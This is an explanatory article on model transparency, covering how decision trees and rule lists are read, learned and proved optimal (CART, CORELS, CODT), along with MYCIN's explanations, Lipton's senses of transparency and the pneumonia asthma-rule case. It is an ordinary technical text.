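# Decision trees, rule lists and sensitivity analysis: what they explain, and why they fall short on deep networks

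## What does it mean for a model to be transparent?

A machine learning model is a procedure that turns facts about a case into a prediction. A bank's model might take in an applicant's age, income and debts and return a probability that the applicant will repay a loan. Each of those inputs is called a feature. In other models, a feature might be the brightness of a pixel or the presence of a word. During training, a program adjusts the model until its predictions fit past cases with known outcomes reasonably well, so no programmer has to write the procedure line by line. The procedure stays fixed after training, and anyone who asks why one applicant scored 0.9 and another 0.3 is asking about that procedure.

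A person can work out what some models will predict just by reading them. A decision tree consists of questions about the input, such as whether income is above 30,000. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule that applies determines the prediction. Learning programs can pick the questions and rules from data, and a small tree or list fits on a sheet of paper. In sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes an input, say by adding 1,000 to the income, and measures how much the output changes, without looking inside the model. All three methods were in use before deep learning, and researchers later applied them to deep neural networks with limited success.

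### How a neural network computes

A neural network is built from small units that combine weighted inputs. The chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* in the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to a cheese festival. The three yes-or-no features are good weather, a willing companion, and nearby public transit. Good weather has a weight of 6, and the other two have weights of 2 each. The unit adds up the weights of the features that are true and outputs "go" if the sum exceeds a threshold of 5. Good weather is therefore enough on its own, while the other two features add up to at most 4 and never affect the decision.

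With a lower threshold of 3, neither a companion (2) nor transit (2) is enough on its own in bad weather, but both together (4) are. This is an interaction, a joint effect of two or more features that is not the sum of their separate effects.

Modern units replace the hard threshold with a smooth curve. The unit first computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, which is the threshold with its sign reversed:

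$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b$$

It then passes $z$ through a nonlinear function, such as the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With the original threshold of 5, good weather alone gives $z = 1$ and an output of about 0.73; bad weather with both other conditions met gives $z = -1$ and about 0.27. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. Because the function is smooth, a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output, so a training program can improve the weights a little at a time. With a hard threshold, a tiny change in one weight can flip the output from 0 to 1 and disrupt every later unit that depends on it.

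A network arranges such units in layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as its inputs, and a deep network has many layers. Without the nonlinear step, a hundred layers could compute nothing that one layer could not, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

Even a toy neural network is large compared with a decision tree. Lecture slides from the University of Oxford, *Neural Networks* (2025), describe one for recognising handwritten digits: 784 inputs, one per pixel, then two layers of 16 units, then 10 outputs. It has a weight for every connection and a bias for every unit, which makes 784·16 + 16 + 16·16 + 16 + 16·10 + 10, or about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). A tree with ten leaves and yes-or-no questions has nine questions, and a given case meets only some of them. One prediction by the digit network takes nearly 13,000 multiplications,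 and the network has no branches that would let a reader skip some of them.

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) object to the phrase "black box" because researchers understand a deep network's operations and can look up every parameter. In a model that predicts salary from age and schooling by multiplying each by one number, a reader can see what each number does. A deep network has millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can easily connect them to anything a person cares about, such as why the model mistook a cat for a dog. The phrase "black box" is still common, and it is useful if it means a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose procedure they cannot follow, either because the owner hides it or because it is too complicated.

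### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

A transparent model, the opposite of a black box, is one whose procedure a person can read and follow without needing a second model to explain it. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. This approach is attractive because the accurate but opaque model can stay as it is, but it is also risky. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and another, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. Lipton warns that these explanations may be plausible without faithfully describing the first model's decisions.

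Many post hoc methods build a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the outputs of a complex one. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, complains that researchers often call the surrogate itself "an explanation", when it is better understood as a tool that can be used to derive statements about the original model. We can judge such a tool by its fidelity or its faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with those of the original model on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is whether an explanation reflects how the original model computes its output.

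Suppose a bank's network refuses everyone under 25, and in the bank's records everyone under 25 happens to rent while everyone older owns a home. A surrogate tree that splits only on whether the applicant rents will match the network on every record, so its fidelity on those records is perfect. But it gives the wrong explanation of the network's decisions, because the network does not use housing. Checking the tree against the old records cannot reveal the error, because they contain no case like a 22-year-old homeowner, for whom the tree and the network would give different answers.

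Explanations can also be local, covering one input and those near it, or global, covering the model's behaviour over all inputs considered. The diagram of a small tree provides both, since one applicant's path is the local explanation and the whole diagram is the global one. A local explanation of a network may not describe its behaviour on other inputs. A saliency map, for example, marks each pixel of an image by how strongly the model's output responds to it, and Lipton points out that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Mittelstadt describes a trade-off between how much a local surrogate reveals, how simple it is, and how large a region of inputs it holds for. He adds that understanding an entire model is practical at present only for relatively simple models.

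The vocabulary is not settled. Mittelstadt reserves "transparency" for questions about how an institution designs, tests and governs a system, and calls the intelligibility of the model "interpretability". Lipton's analysis is still the usual starting point for questions about the model itself.

### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton argued that people who call a model transparent may mean any of three things. The strictest is simulatability, meaning that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A tree with three questions about age, income and debt is simulatable, since a bank clerk could work through it by hand in a few seconds. Lipton also noted that as a tree grows, its total size may increase much faster than the length of a path from the top to a leaf. A clerk might therefore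 be able to simulate any single prediction of a tree that is too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has a meaning. Lipton's example is a tree node that can be described in plain words, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Even a short tree fails this test if its questions are about an anonymous "column 17". However, a part with a clear meaning can still mislead. In a linear model of flu risk (one that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results), the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

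Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure rather than the finished model. For linear models, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. When Lipton wrote, deep learning's training procedures worked well in practice, but researchers did not understand how and could not guarantee success on a new problem.

Later authors have kept the three names but loosened the meaning of the last, algorithmic transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates it with nearest-neighbour classification, which finds the stored case most similar to the new one and copies its label. The example shows how the model predicts more clearly than how it learns. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study, requires that the mathematical process from input to output be fully open to scrutiny. Taken literally,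 that would include every neural network whose weights are public, as Rudner and Toner's point about visible parameters shows. Lipton's version, which requires understanding the learning algorithm, is harder to satisfy. A claim that a model "is transparent" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sense the speaker means.

### MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

Expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules, had a working form of transparency decades before anyone drew these distinctions. The best-known case is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on diagnosing and treating infections. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, one developer had added a command that displayed the rule under consideration in program code.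 The group realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the question the program was asking the physician, and they developed the idea into two commands, WHY and HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation with the program MYCIN, whose fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The user typed WHY, and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply: the organism was already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), and if the infection did not come from the hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. When the user typed WHY again, the program replied with its higher-level goal, which was to identify the organism. The user could type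 HOW to see the grounds for the facts in the rule, and the program cited Rule 027 for "facultative" and the user's own answer to question 11 for the gram stain.

This was possible because every rule was built from a library of 60 pieces, each with a template for turning it into English, and because the program recorded which rules it had tried for each goal and why any had failed. The explanation was faithful without a surrogate because it was a printout of rules that had actually run. The retrospective chapter reports a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

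MYCIN still could not explain a good deal, as Clancey found when he tried to teach medical students from its rules (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*). One rule barred tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule base did not contain this reason. The program also could not give a medical reason for considering one hypothesis before another, because it often just tried the relevant rules in numerical order. A person reading a transparent model can see which rule fired, but may need information from outside the model to judge whether the rule is a good one.

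### Auditing a decision

By 2013 it was a common view that the most powerful methods tend to be the least transparent. Luke Muehlhauser summarised this view in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. He writes that testing a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but tests cannot cover every combination of inputs, and a system open to inspection allows further checks. He quotes a 2009 engineering thesis that classes neural networks as accurate but hard to interpret, and rule systems, decision trees and linear models as interpretable but usually less accurate. He also mentions attempts to extract readable rules from networks, which he judged fairly primitive.

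In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2011) illustrate why a model's transparency matters to an auditor. They imagine a bank that uses a learned model to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that this is impossible because the model never receives applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when someone submits ten apparently equally qualified applications, the model accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the model is a complicated neural network, they write, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, this happens. If it is a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it uses address information about applicants who were born or used to live in mostly poor areas.

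This thought experiment assumes a tree small enough to read, with a clearly labeled address feature. It also somewhat understates what an auditor can do without opening the model. The ten applications already establish the pattern, and the auditor could resubmit the same application with only the address changed to see whether the answer flips, which is the simplest form of sensitivity analysis. But an auditor who can read the tree can see the address in it, while one without access to the model has to test features one at a time and then in combinations, since an interaction may hide the effect of any single change.

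Muehlhauser questioned the common view because he wondered how transparency changes with scale. A logic-based system with 200 rules may well be more transparent than a Bayesian network (a set of variables joined by probabilities) with 200 nodes. He was less sure about 100,000 rules against 100,000 nodes, since one can at least query the Bayesian network for what it implies about a particular matter, and the rule system may not allow even that. Lipton later extended this doubt to neural networks, arguing that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a comparatively compact network. The 2026 benchmark accordingly caps the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable.

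How transparent a large model is depends heavily on its structure. A balanced tree with 100,000 leaves decides any case with at most 17 yes-or-no questions, so our clerk could still trace why one applicant was refused. A list of 100,000 rules is harder to understand, because rule 60,000 decides a case only if none of the 59,999 rules before it applies, and nobody can tell which applicants it covers without knowing all of those. Even if each rule is in plain English, it is unclear whether the whole list is transparent.

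## How do decision trees and rule lists decide, and how are they learned?

Decision trees and rule lists both sort cases into groups and give every case in a group the same prediction. They differ in how a case reaches its group.

Suppose a tree uses only an applicant's income and debts. It first tests whether income is above 30,000. If so, it tests whether debts are above 40,000; if not, it tests whether debts are above 5,000. On both branches, debts above the threshold lead to a leaf marked "default", and other debts lead to a leaf marked "repay". For an applicant with an income of 42,000 and debts of 12,000, the tree predicts "repay". For someone with the same debts and an income of 25,000, it predicts "default". The effect of debts depends on income, which is called an interaction, and the tree represents it by using a different debt threshold on each branch.

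We can draw this tree on a chart with income along the bottom and debts up the side. The first question is a vertical line at 30,000, and each of the other questions is a horizontal line on one side of it. The lines cut the chart into four rectangles, one for each leaf. With three features the rectangles become boxes, and the same idea extends to any number of features. Every applicant falls into exactly one box, and the prediction is constant inside it. For someone with debts of 12,000, raising income from 29,999 to 30,001 reverses the prediction, but raising it from 31,000 to 300,000 changes nothing. The sides of the boxes are always parallel to the axes because each question is about one feature. If the outcome depends on whether debts exceed half of income, the true boundary slopes, and the tree can only approximate it with a staircase of small boxes unless someone adds the ratio of debts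 to income as a feature.

*Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović, 2026) defines a tree's size as its number of questions and its depth as the largest number of questions on any path to a leaf. The loan tree has size 3 and depth 2. A tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ leaves.

### A rule list for predicting rearrest

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, published a rule list that predicts whether a person will face a new criminal charge within two years. They learned it from records that the news organisation ProPublica had released on people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. There are three rules and a default:

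1. If the person is 18–20 years old and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has 2–3 prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A 19-year-old man with no prior offences matches rule 1, so the other rules don't affect his prediction. A 22-year-old with two priors fails rule 1 and matches rule 2. A 45-year-old with five priors fails the first two rules and matches rule 3. A 45-year-old with three priors matches no rule and gets the default prediction.

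Unusually, the order of the three rules in this list doesn't affect its predictions, because all three predict yes. Angelino and colleagues also learned lists that predict whether New York police will find a weapon on someone they have stopped and searched. One of them predicts yes if the reason for the stop was a suspicious object; otherwise no if the stop was outdoors; otherwise yes. It predicts yes for someone stopped outdoors because of a suspicious object, but would predict no if the first two rules were swapped. The second rule therefore applies only to outdoor stops made for some other reason.

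### Converting one into the other

Any tree can become a rule list with one rule per leaf. Each rule's conditions are the answers on the path to its leaf. One rule for the loan tree would be "if income is above 30,000 and debts are above 40,000, predict default". Each case reaches only one leaf, so it matches only one rule, and the rules can go in any order.

A rule list can also be written as a tree. If one question may contain a whole rule, the list is already a tree, in which "yes" leads to a leaf and "no" to the next rule. If each question may concern only one feature, the conversion is messier, and the rearrest list becomes a tree with six questions and seven leaves. The tree first checks whether the person is 20 or younger. For those who are, it checks sex and then, for women, whether there are more than three priors. For everyone else, it checks whether they are 23 or younger and then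 checks their priors. The question about more than three priors appears twice because people can fail rule 1 by age or by sex, and both groups still have to go through the rest of the list. A long list of rules with several conditions each may need many such copies. But the tree makes it easier to see that, for people aged 21–23, rules 2 and 3 together predict yes for anyone with two or more priors.

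Whether a tree or a rule list is more compact depends on how size is measured. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) cites a 1987 result by the computer scientist Ronald Rivest that rule lists of a given size can express strictly more than trees of that size, and infers that lists can be more compact. Here, a tree's size is its depth, and a list's size is the largest number of conditions in any one rule, regardless of how many rules it has. A tree of depth 3 can always be converted into a list whose rules have at most three conditions, but a list of thirty one-condition rules has no equivalent among trees of depth 1, which contain only one question. Angelino and colleagues instead measure a list's depth by its number of rules. By that measure, there are far more trees than lists of the same depth, because a tree can keep branching on both sides.

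### Growing a tree one question at a time

Programs have learned decision trees from data since the 1960s. The best-known programs are CART (1984), ID3 (1986) and C4.5 (1993). All three start with a single leaf and repeatedly replace a leaf with a question, choosing the question that most improves some measure of how well the leaves separate the labels (Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues, 2021, *Reasoning-Based Learning of Interpretable ML Models*).

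CART's usual measure for classification is Gini impurity. For a group of cases in which a share $p_k$ has label $k$, it is

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

This is the probability that two cases drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 when all the labels agree, and with two labels it peaks at 0.5 when they are evenly split.

Suppose a bank has records of ten loans, of which six were repaid and four ended in default. The impurity is $1 - 0.6^2 - 0.4^2 = 0.48$. Splitting on high or low income gives one group with 5 repaid and 1 defaulted, which has impurity 0.278, and another with 1 repaid and 3 defaulted, which has impurity 0.375. The program weights each group by its share of the loans:

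$$\frac{6}{10}\cdot 0.278 + \frac{4}{10}\cdot 0.375 = 0.317$$

Splitting on home ownership gives one group with 4 repaid and 1 defaulted (impurity 0.32) and another with 2 repaid and 3 defaulted (impurity 0.48), so the weighted impurity is 0.40. Splitting on income gives a lower impurity, so the tree splits on income first.

The program uses impurity instead of counting wrong predictions because a useful question can leave the number of errors unchanged. If a question separates a single repaid loan from the other nine, the best prediction for both groups is still "repay" and there are still four errors, but the weighted impurity falls from 0.48 to 0.44. ID3 and C4.5 use entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which behaves similarly. In the loan example, entropy falls from 0.971 to 0.715 with income and to 0.846 with home ownership, so income is again the better choice. If the target is a number,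 such as a salary, each leaf holds the average of its cases and the program minimises the squared error.

For a numerical feature, the program also has to choose a threshold, so it sorts the cases and tries the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring values. Ten different incomes give nine possible questions. Once it has picked a question, it splits the cases into two groups and repeats the process on each. It never goes back to check whether a different first question would have led to a better tree. Methods like this are called greedy, and they are fast. Van der Linden and colleagues say they take about as long as sorting the data.

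### Where greedy learning fails

Suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up, and a dataset contains all four combinations of the switches equally often. The light is on in half of the cases, so the impurity is 0.5. Splitting on the first switch leaves the weighted impurity at 0.5, because the light is still on half the time whether that switch is up or down. The same is true of the second switch. A greedy program therefore calculates no gain from either split, although a tree with three questions predicts the light perfectly.

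If the program stops when no question helps, it returns a single leaf that is right half of the time. If it continues, it may do worse than pick a switch at random when the data include an irrelevant feature, such as whether it was raining. In a finite dataset, the light will probably have been on slightly more often in one kind of weather, and this chance difference is enough to make rain the first question. The tree then has to repeat the three questions about the switches on each side, for a total of seven questions. A few more irrelevant features can double the size of the tree several times. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a 1974 proof that a greedy tree can be arbitrarily larger than the best one.

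This failure happens only when the features have no effect individually. In most datasets, features that interact also have some effect on their own, as income and debts do, so the greedy program can find one to start with.

### Pruning

Greedy programs also tend to grow trees that are too large. In the low-income group above, one loan was repaid and three were not. If the person who repaid happens to be the only one over 60, a question about age produces two pure leaves. But only one loan supports the conclusion that older low-income applicants repay. A program that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure will overfit, meaning it will fit many accidents like this that won't recur in new data.

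Pruning removes questions after the tree has grown. CART adds a penalty for each leaf to the number of training errors and cuts any branch whose removal lowers the total. Suppose the penalty is 1.5 errors per leaf. With the age question, the low-income branch has no errors and two leaves, for a total of 3. Without it, the branch has one error and one leaf, for a total of 2.5, so CART removes the age question. It keeps the income question, because the tree then has two errors and two leaves, for a total of 5, while a single leaf for all ten loans would have four errors, for a total of 5.5. Practitioners usually choose the penalty by trying several values and keeping the one whose tree predicts best on cases held back from training.

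The hallway light helps explain why CART grows the tree first and prunes it later, rather than stopping as soon as a question fails to help. A question about the first switch is useless until the tree also includes one about the second. If CART keeps adding questions, it will find both, and the pruning step will then evaluate the complete branch and keep it. But pruning can only remove questions, so if the question at the top of the tree is about rain, pruning won't replace it with one about a switch.

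### Learning a rule list

Rivest introduced rule lists in 1987 under the name decision lists, along with a simple algorithm for learning them. Given a maximum number of conditions per rule, the algorithm looks for any rule that matches at least one of the remaining cases and whose matching cases all have the same label. It adds that rule to the list, removes the cases the rule matches, and repeats.

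If some list of this kind fits the data perfectly, the procedure never gets stuck or has to undo a step. After any number of removals, the perfect list still fits the remaining cases, so the procedure can always choose the first rule in that list that matches any of them. This is a much better guarantee than greedy tree growing offers, but it doesn't hold for realistic data. Two people of the same age and sex with the same number of priors may have different outcomes, and then no list is perfect. Later greedy programs, such as CN2 and RIPPER, accept rules that are right most of the time, and an early choice can again make later rules worse.

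Bayesian rule lists were developed in the 2010s to try to search more widely. Each possible list's score combines how well it fits the data with a prior probability that is higher for lists with few, short rules. The program moves between lists by making small random changes, such as adding, removing or moving a rule, and spends most of its time on lists with high scores. Angelino and colleagues observe that such searches get stuck less often with lists than with trees, because the space of lists is smaller and simpler. They object that nobody can tell whether the resulting list is the best one, or how far it is from the best.

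### How CORELS proves that a list is the best

Angelino and colleagues wrote CORELS, the program behind the rearrest list, to remove this doubt. It minimises

$$R = \ell + \lambda K$$

where $\ell$ is the fraction of training cases that the list gets wrong, $K$ is the number of rules apart from the default, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by more than one percentage point to be worth adding.

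CORELS starts from a fixed set of candidate conditions. In the main rearrest experiments, there were about 122 of them, each built from one or two of 13 yes-or-no features. Each rule predicts the more common label among the cases it captures, so CORELS only has to choose the conditions and their order. Even so, there are about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 25 billion of five. CORELS avoids checking most of them by using branch-and-bound. It builds lists one rule at a time and abandons a partial list as soon as it can prove that no continuation will beat the best list found so far.

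The main bound works because the first rule that matches a case determines its prediction. Every continuation of a partial list therefore repeats the mistakes the list makes on the cases it captures. The error from those mistakes plus the penalty for the rules so far is a lower limit on $R$ for every continuation. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the best complete list so far scores 0.36. If the four rules in a partial list misclassify 31% of all cases, the lower limit is 0.31 + 0.04 = 0.35. With a default added, this list might still beat 0.36. But a fifth rule would raise the limit to 0.36, so CORELS can discard every longer list that begins with these four rules.

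A few other bounds cut the search further:

- Each rule in the best list must correctly classify at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the data. Otherwise, deleting it would save more in penalty than it could cost in errors. With $\lambda$ at 0.005 and 6,217 people in a training set, a rule has to be right about at least 32 people.
- Two partial lists with the same rules in a different order capture the same people and leave the same people for later rules. CORELS only needs to continue the one with the lower limit. With 1,000 candidates and lists of up to ten rules, this lowers the maximum number of partial lists from about $10^{30}$ to $2.7 \times 10^{24}$.
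- If several people have identical features and different outcomes, any list must be wrong about some of them. When a partial list has not captured these people yet, CORELS can add the unavoidable errors to its lower limit.

The search ends when no partial list remains, and the best list found is then certain to be optimal. Angelino and colleagues report that CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and needed about ten minutes to rule out all others. Ignatiev and colleagues see the number of features as the main limit, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with it. The largest dataset that Angelino and colleagues used fits this view, since it had 325,800 police stops but at most 28 candidate conditions.

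The certificate covers only lists made from the candidates supplied, scored on one training set with one value of $\lambda$. A list with a three-condition rule might do better on the rearrest data, but CORELS would not have considered it. The best list also depends on the training set. When Angelino and colleagues trained on ten overlapping portions of the data, the best list had three rules for seven portions and a fourth rule for the other three.

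### Falling rule lists and falling trees

In a falling rule list, which Fulton Wang and Cynthia Rudin introduced in 2015, each rule gives a probability, and the probabilities decrease down the list. The first rule might pick out patients with an 80% risk of dying, the next those with a 50% risk, and the default might give everyone else a 4% risk. A doctor deciding which patients to see first may want this ordering as well as a low error rate, because the rules at the top identify the most urgent patients.

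This requirement makes learning harder. CORELS can drop a rule that captures very few people, but in a falling list those people then move to later rules, where they may raise the risk above that of an earlier rule. Angelino and colleagues note that even their basic bounds on how many cases a rule must capture do not hold for falling lists. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither of the two published methods for falling lists could guarantee finding the best list, and that a list's single path is itself a severe restriction.

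Their alternative is a falling tree, which may branch on both sides. Along any path down from the first question, leaves that branch off earlier must have a higher risk than those that branch off later. GRAVITree, the program that learns these trees, adds a penalty for each question that leads to further questions on both sides. A rule list has no such questions, so a larger penalty keeps the tree closer to a list. GRAVITree returns all the near-optimal falling trees so that a doctor can choose among them.

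The falling requirement also speeds up GRAVITree's search. Suppose the last leaf on a path has a risk of 30% and a proposed question would create a group further down in which 40% of patients died. No matter how the program divides that group, at least one part must have a risk of 40% or more, because an average cannot be higher than every value in it. This would break the requirement, so the program can discard the question without exploring what follows it.

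### Finding the best tree

The corresponding problem for ordinary trees is to find the tree, up to a certain depth, that minimises training errors plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each question. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

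A special case shows why finding the smallest tree is hard. Suppose a factory has one sound part and a hundred parts with different faults. Each available test detects some of the faults, and no test reacts to the sound part. A tree that separates the sound part from all the others must put enough tests on the sound part's path to detect every fault, because an undetected faulty part would end up in the same leaf. The smallest tree therefore uses the smallest collection of tests that covers all the faults. Finding that collection is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. A greedy program would pick the test that best separates the parts at each step and could easily finish with more tests than necessary. The smallest tree here is also a rule list, so the same difficulty applies to rule lists.

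The number of possibilities also grows quickly with depth. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) gives the worst case for any branch-and-bound method as $(2k)^d$ subproblems, for $k$ yes-or-no features and depth $d$, because each level offers a choice of $k$ questions and each question creates two groups. With 20 features and depth 5, this is about 100 million. But a particular dataset may be easier than the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, also point out that general-purpose solvers for one large family of problems that are hard in the worst case have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

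Specialised tree solvers can work on the two sides of a question separately because, once the first question is fixed, the best subtree for high-income applicants doesn't depend on the subtree for low-income applicants. The solver also tracks the minimum number of errors each side must make. Suppose the best complete tree so far makes 50 errors and there is no penalty for questions. The solver tries a new first question and proves that the left side will make at least 30 errors. To beat the best tree, the right side must then make fewer than 20. If the solver can prove that the right side will make at least 20, it drops the question without finding the best subtree for either side.

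The solver can also use similar questions to limit how few errors a tree could make. Suppose the best possible tree that begins with "is income above 30,000?" makes 60 errors. Moving the threshold to 31,000 sends only the applicants between the two values to the other side. If there are six of them, the new tree must make at least 54 errors, which is still more than the 50 made by the best tree found so far. The solver can therefore skip every nearby threshold that moves fewer than ten people.

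Caching saves work when the same group of cases turns up more than once. High-income homeowners are the same people whether the tree splits on income first or on home ownership first, so the solver can store their best subtree and look it up next time. DL8 solved and combined subproblems this way in 2007, and DL8.5 added branch-and-bound in 2020. Ignatiev and colleagues report that DL8.5 was about ten times faster than earlier methods.

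Researchers disagree about how much caching helps. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) says that methods combining caching with branch-and-bound scale well to larger datasets and deeper trees. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) tested ConTree, a solver for numerical features that Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025) presented in *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*. In extreme cases, ConTree examined millions of trees without reusing a single stored result. Two of ConTree's three developers seem to have come to a similar view, since their 2026 solver, CODT, has no cache. Van der Linden and colleagues explain that earlier solvers reduced each numerical feature to a few yes-or-no questions, so the same groups of people came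 up often, but with thousands of possible thresholds, two different paths rarely lead to exactly the same group.

### How long the solvers take

van der Linden and colleagues ran CODT on 16 classification datasets, using eight processor cores and a limit of 15 minutes. They set the penalty per question to zero, so only the depth limit kept the trees small. Some of their results for proving that a tree is optimal are:

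| Dataset | Cases | Features | Distinct feature values | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raisin | 900 | 7 | 6,289 | under 1 s | 259 s |
| Segment | 2,310 | 18 | 14,910 | under 1 s | 516 s |
| Page | 5,473 | 10 | 9,082 | 1 s | 727 s |
| Magic | 19,020 | 10 | 147,097 | 26 s | not finished |
| Skin | 245,057 | 3 | 765 | 4 s | 230 s |

One more level of depth increases the running time much more than a larger number of cases does. Skin has over 200 times as many cases as Raisin, but it took slightly less time at depth 4, probably because its three features have only 765 distinct values between them. For Magic, with about 147,000 possible questions and depth 3, the worst-case formula allows roughly $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ subproblems, but CODT finished in 26 seconds, which gives an idea of how much the bounds reduce the search.

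CODT was not always the fastest solver, since ConTree, running on a single core, beat it at depth 4 on Raisin, Segment, Page and Skin. GOSDT, an influential solver from 2020, ran out of memory on every dataset at depth 3, but the test put it at a disadvantage. GOSDT needs yes-or-no features, and the test supplied one for every possible threshold instead of the coarse groupings its developers designed it for. Older approaches that translate the problem for a general-purpose solver typically handle fewer than a thousand cases and a depth of three.

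People who need deeper trees can give up the proof that the tree is optimal. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* describes a method that searches thoroughly only near the top of the tree and chooses the lower questions greedily. In theory this cuts the running time by a factor that grows like $k^{(d-1)/2}(d/2)!$, where $k$ is the number of features and $d$ is the depth. For 20 features and depth 5, the first term alone is 400. Another option is to stop an exact solver early. CODT starts with the greedy tree and keeps the best improvement it has found, so it can return a tree whenever it is stopped. CA-ConTree, a 2026 variant of ConTree that searches outwards from the greedy tree, improves on ConTree's early answers at depth 5 and beyond. However, it failed to prove optimality on any of the datasets within 15 minutes, including one with 1,372 cases that CODT and ConTree solve in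 milliseconds at depth 3. At depths 5 and 6, almost every search in the comparison ran out of time, leaving a tree that may well be optimal but hasn't been proven so.

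## What can a person learn by reading a tree or a rule list?

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) The researchers chose logistic regression anyway, because of something they had read in the output of a third program.

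That program learned if-then rules from the patients' records, and one rule was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the researchers asked the project's doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing problems early and get help sooner, and hospitals usually admitted them straight to intensive care. This earlier and more intensive care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their risk.

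A reader could see that the rule was suspicious without knowing statistics or much medicine. Once the doctors had explained it, the researchers could delete it. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and they could correct it by changing the negative weight on asthma to zero or a positive number. They could also have repaired the neural network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma feature, but they rejected it because they didn't know what else was wrong with it. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnancy. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and no one would have known to look for this.

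Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern because the rule program had, but they don't report a test. It's a reasonable guess, since the pattern was strong enough for two simpler models to find. Someone could have checked by giving the network the same patient with and without asthma, although the rule was the reason to check asthma.

The rule program also missed some patterns. About twenty years later, Caruana's group trained a generalized additive model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. This kind of model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so a person can look at the curves one by one. The group's model had learned the asthma pattern, and also that heart disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death, presumably for similar reasons. Caruana believes the 1990s network had learned these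 patterns too, but the rule program had no rules about them. Reading a model shows what that model has learned, and a more accurate model trained on the same data may have learned more.

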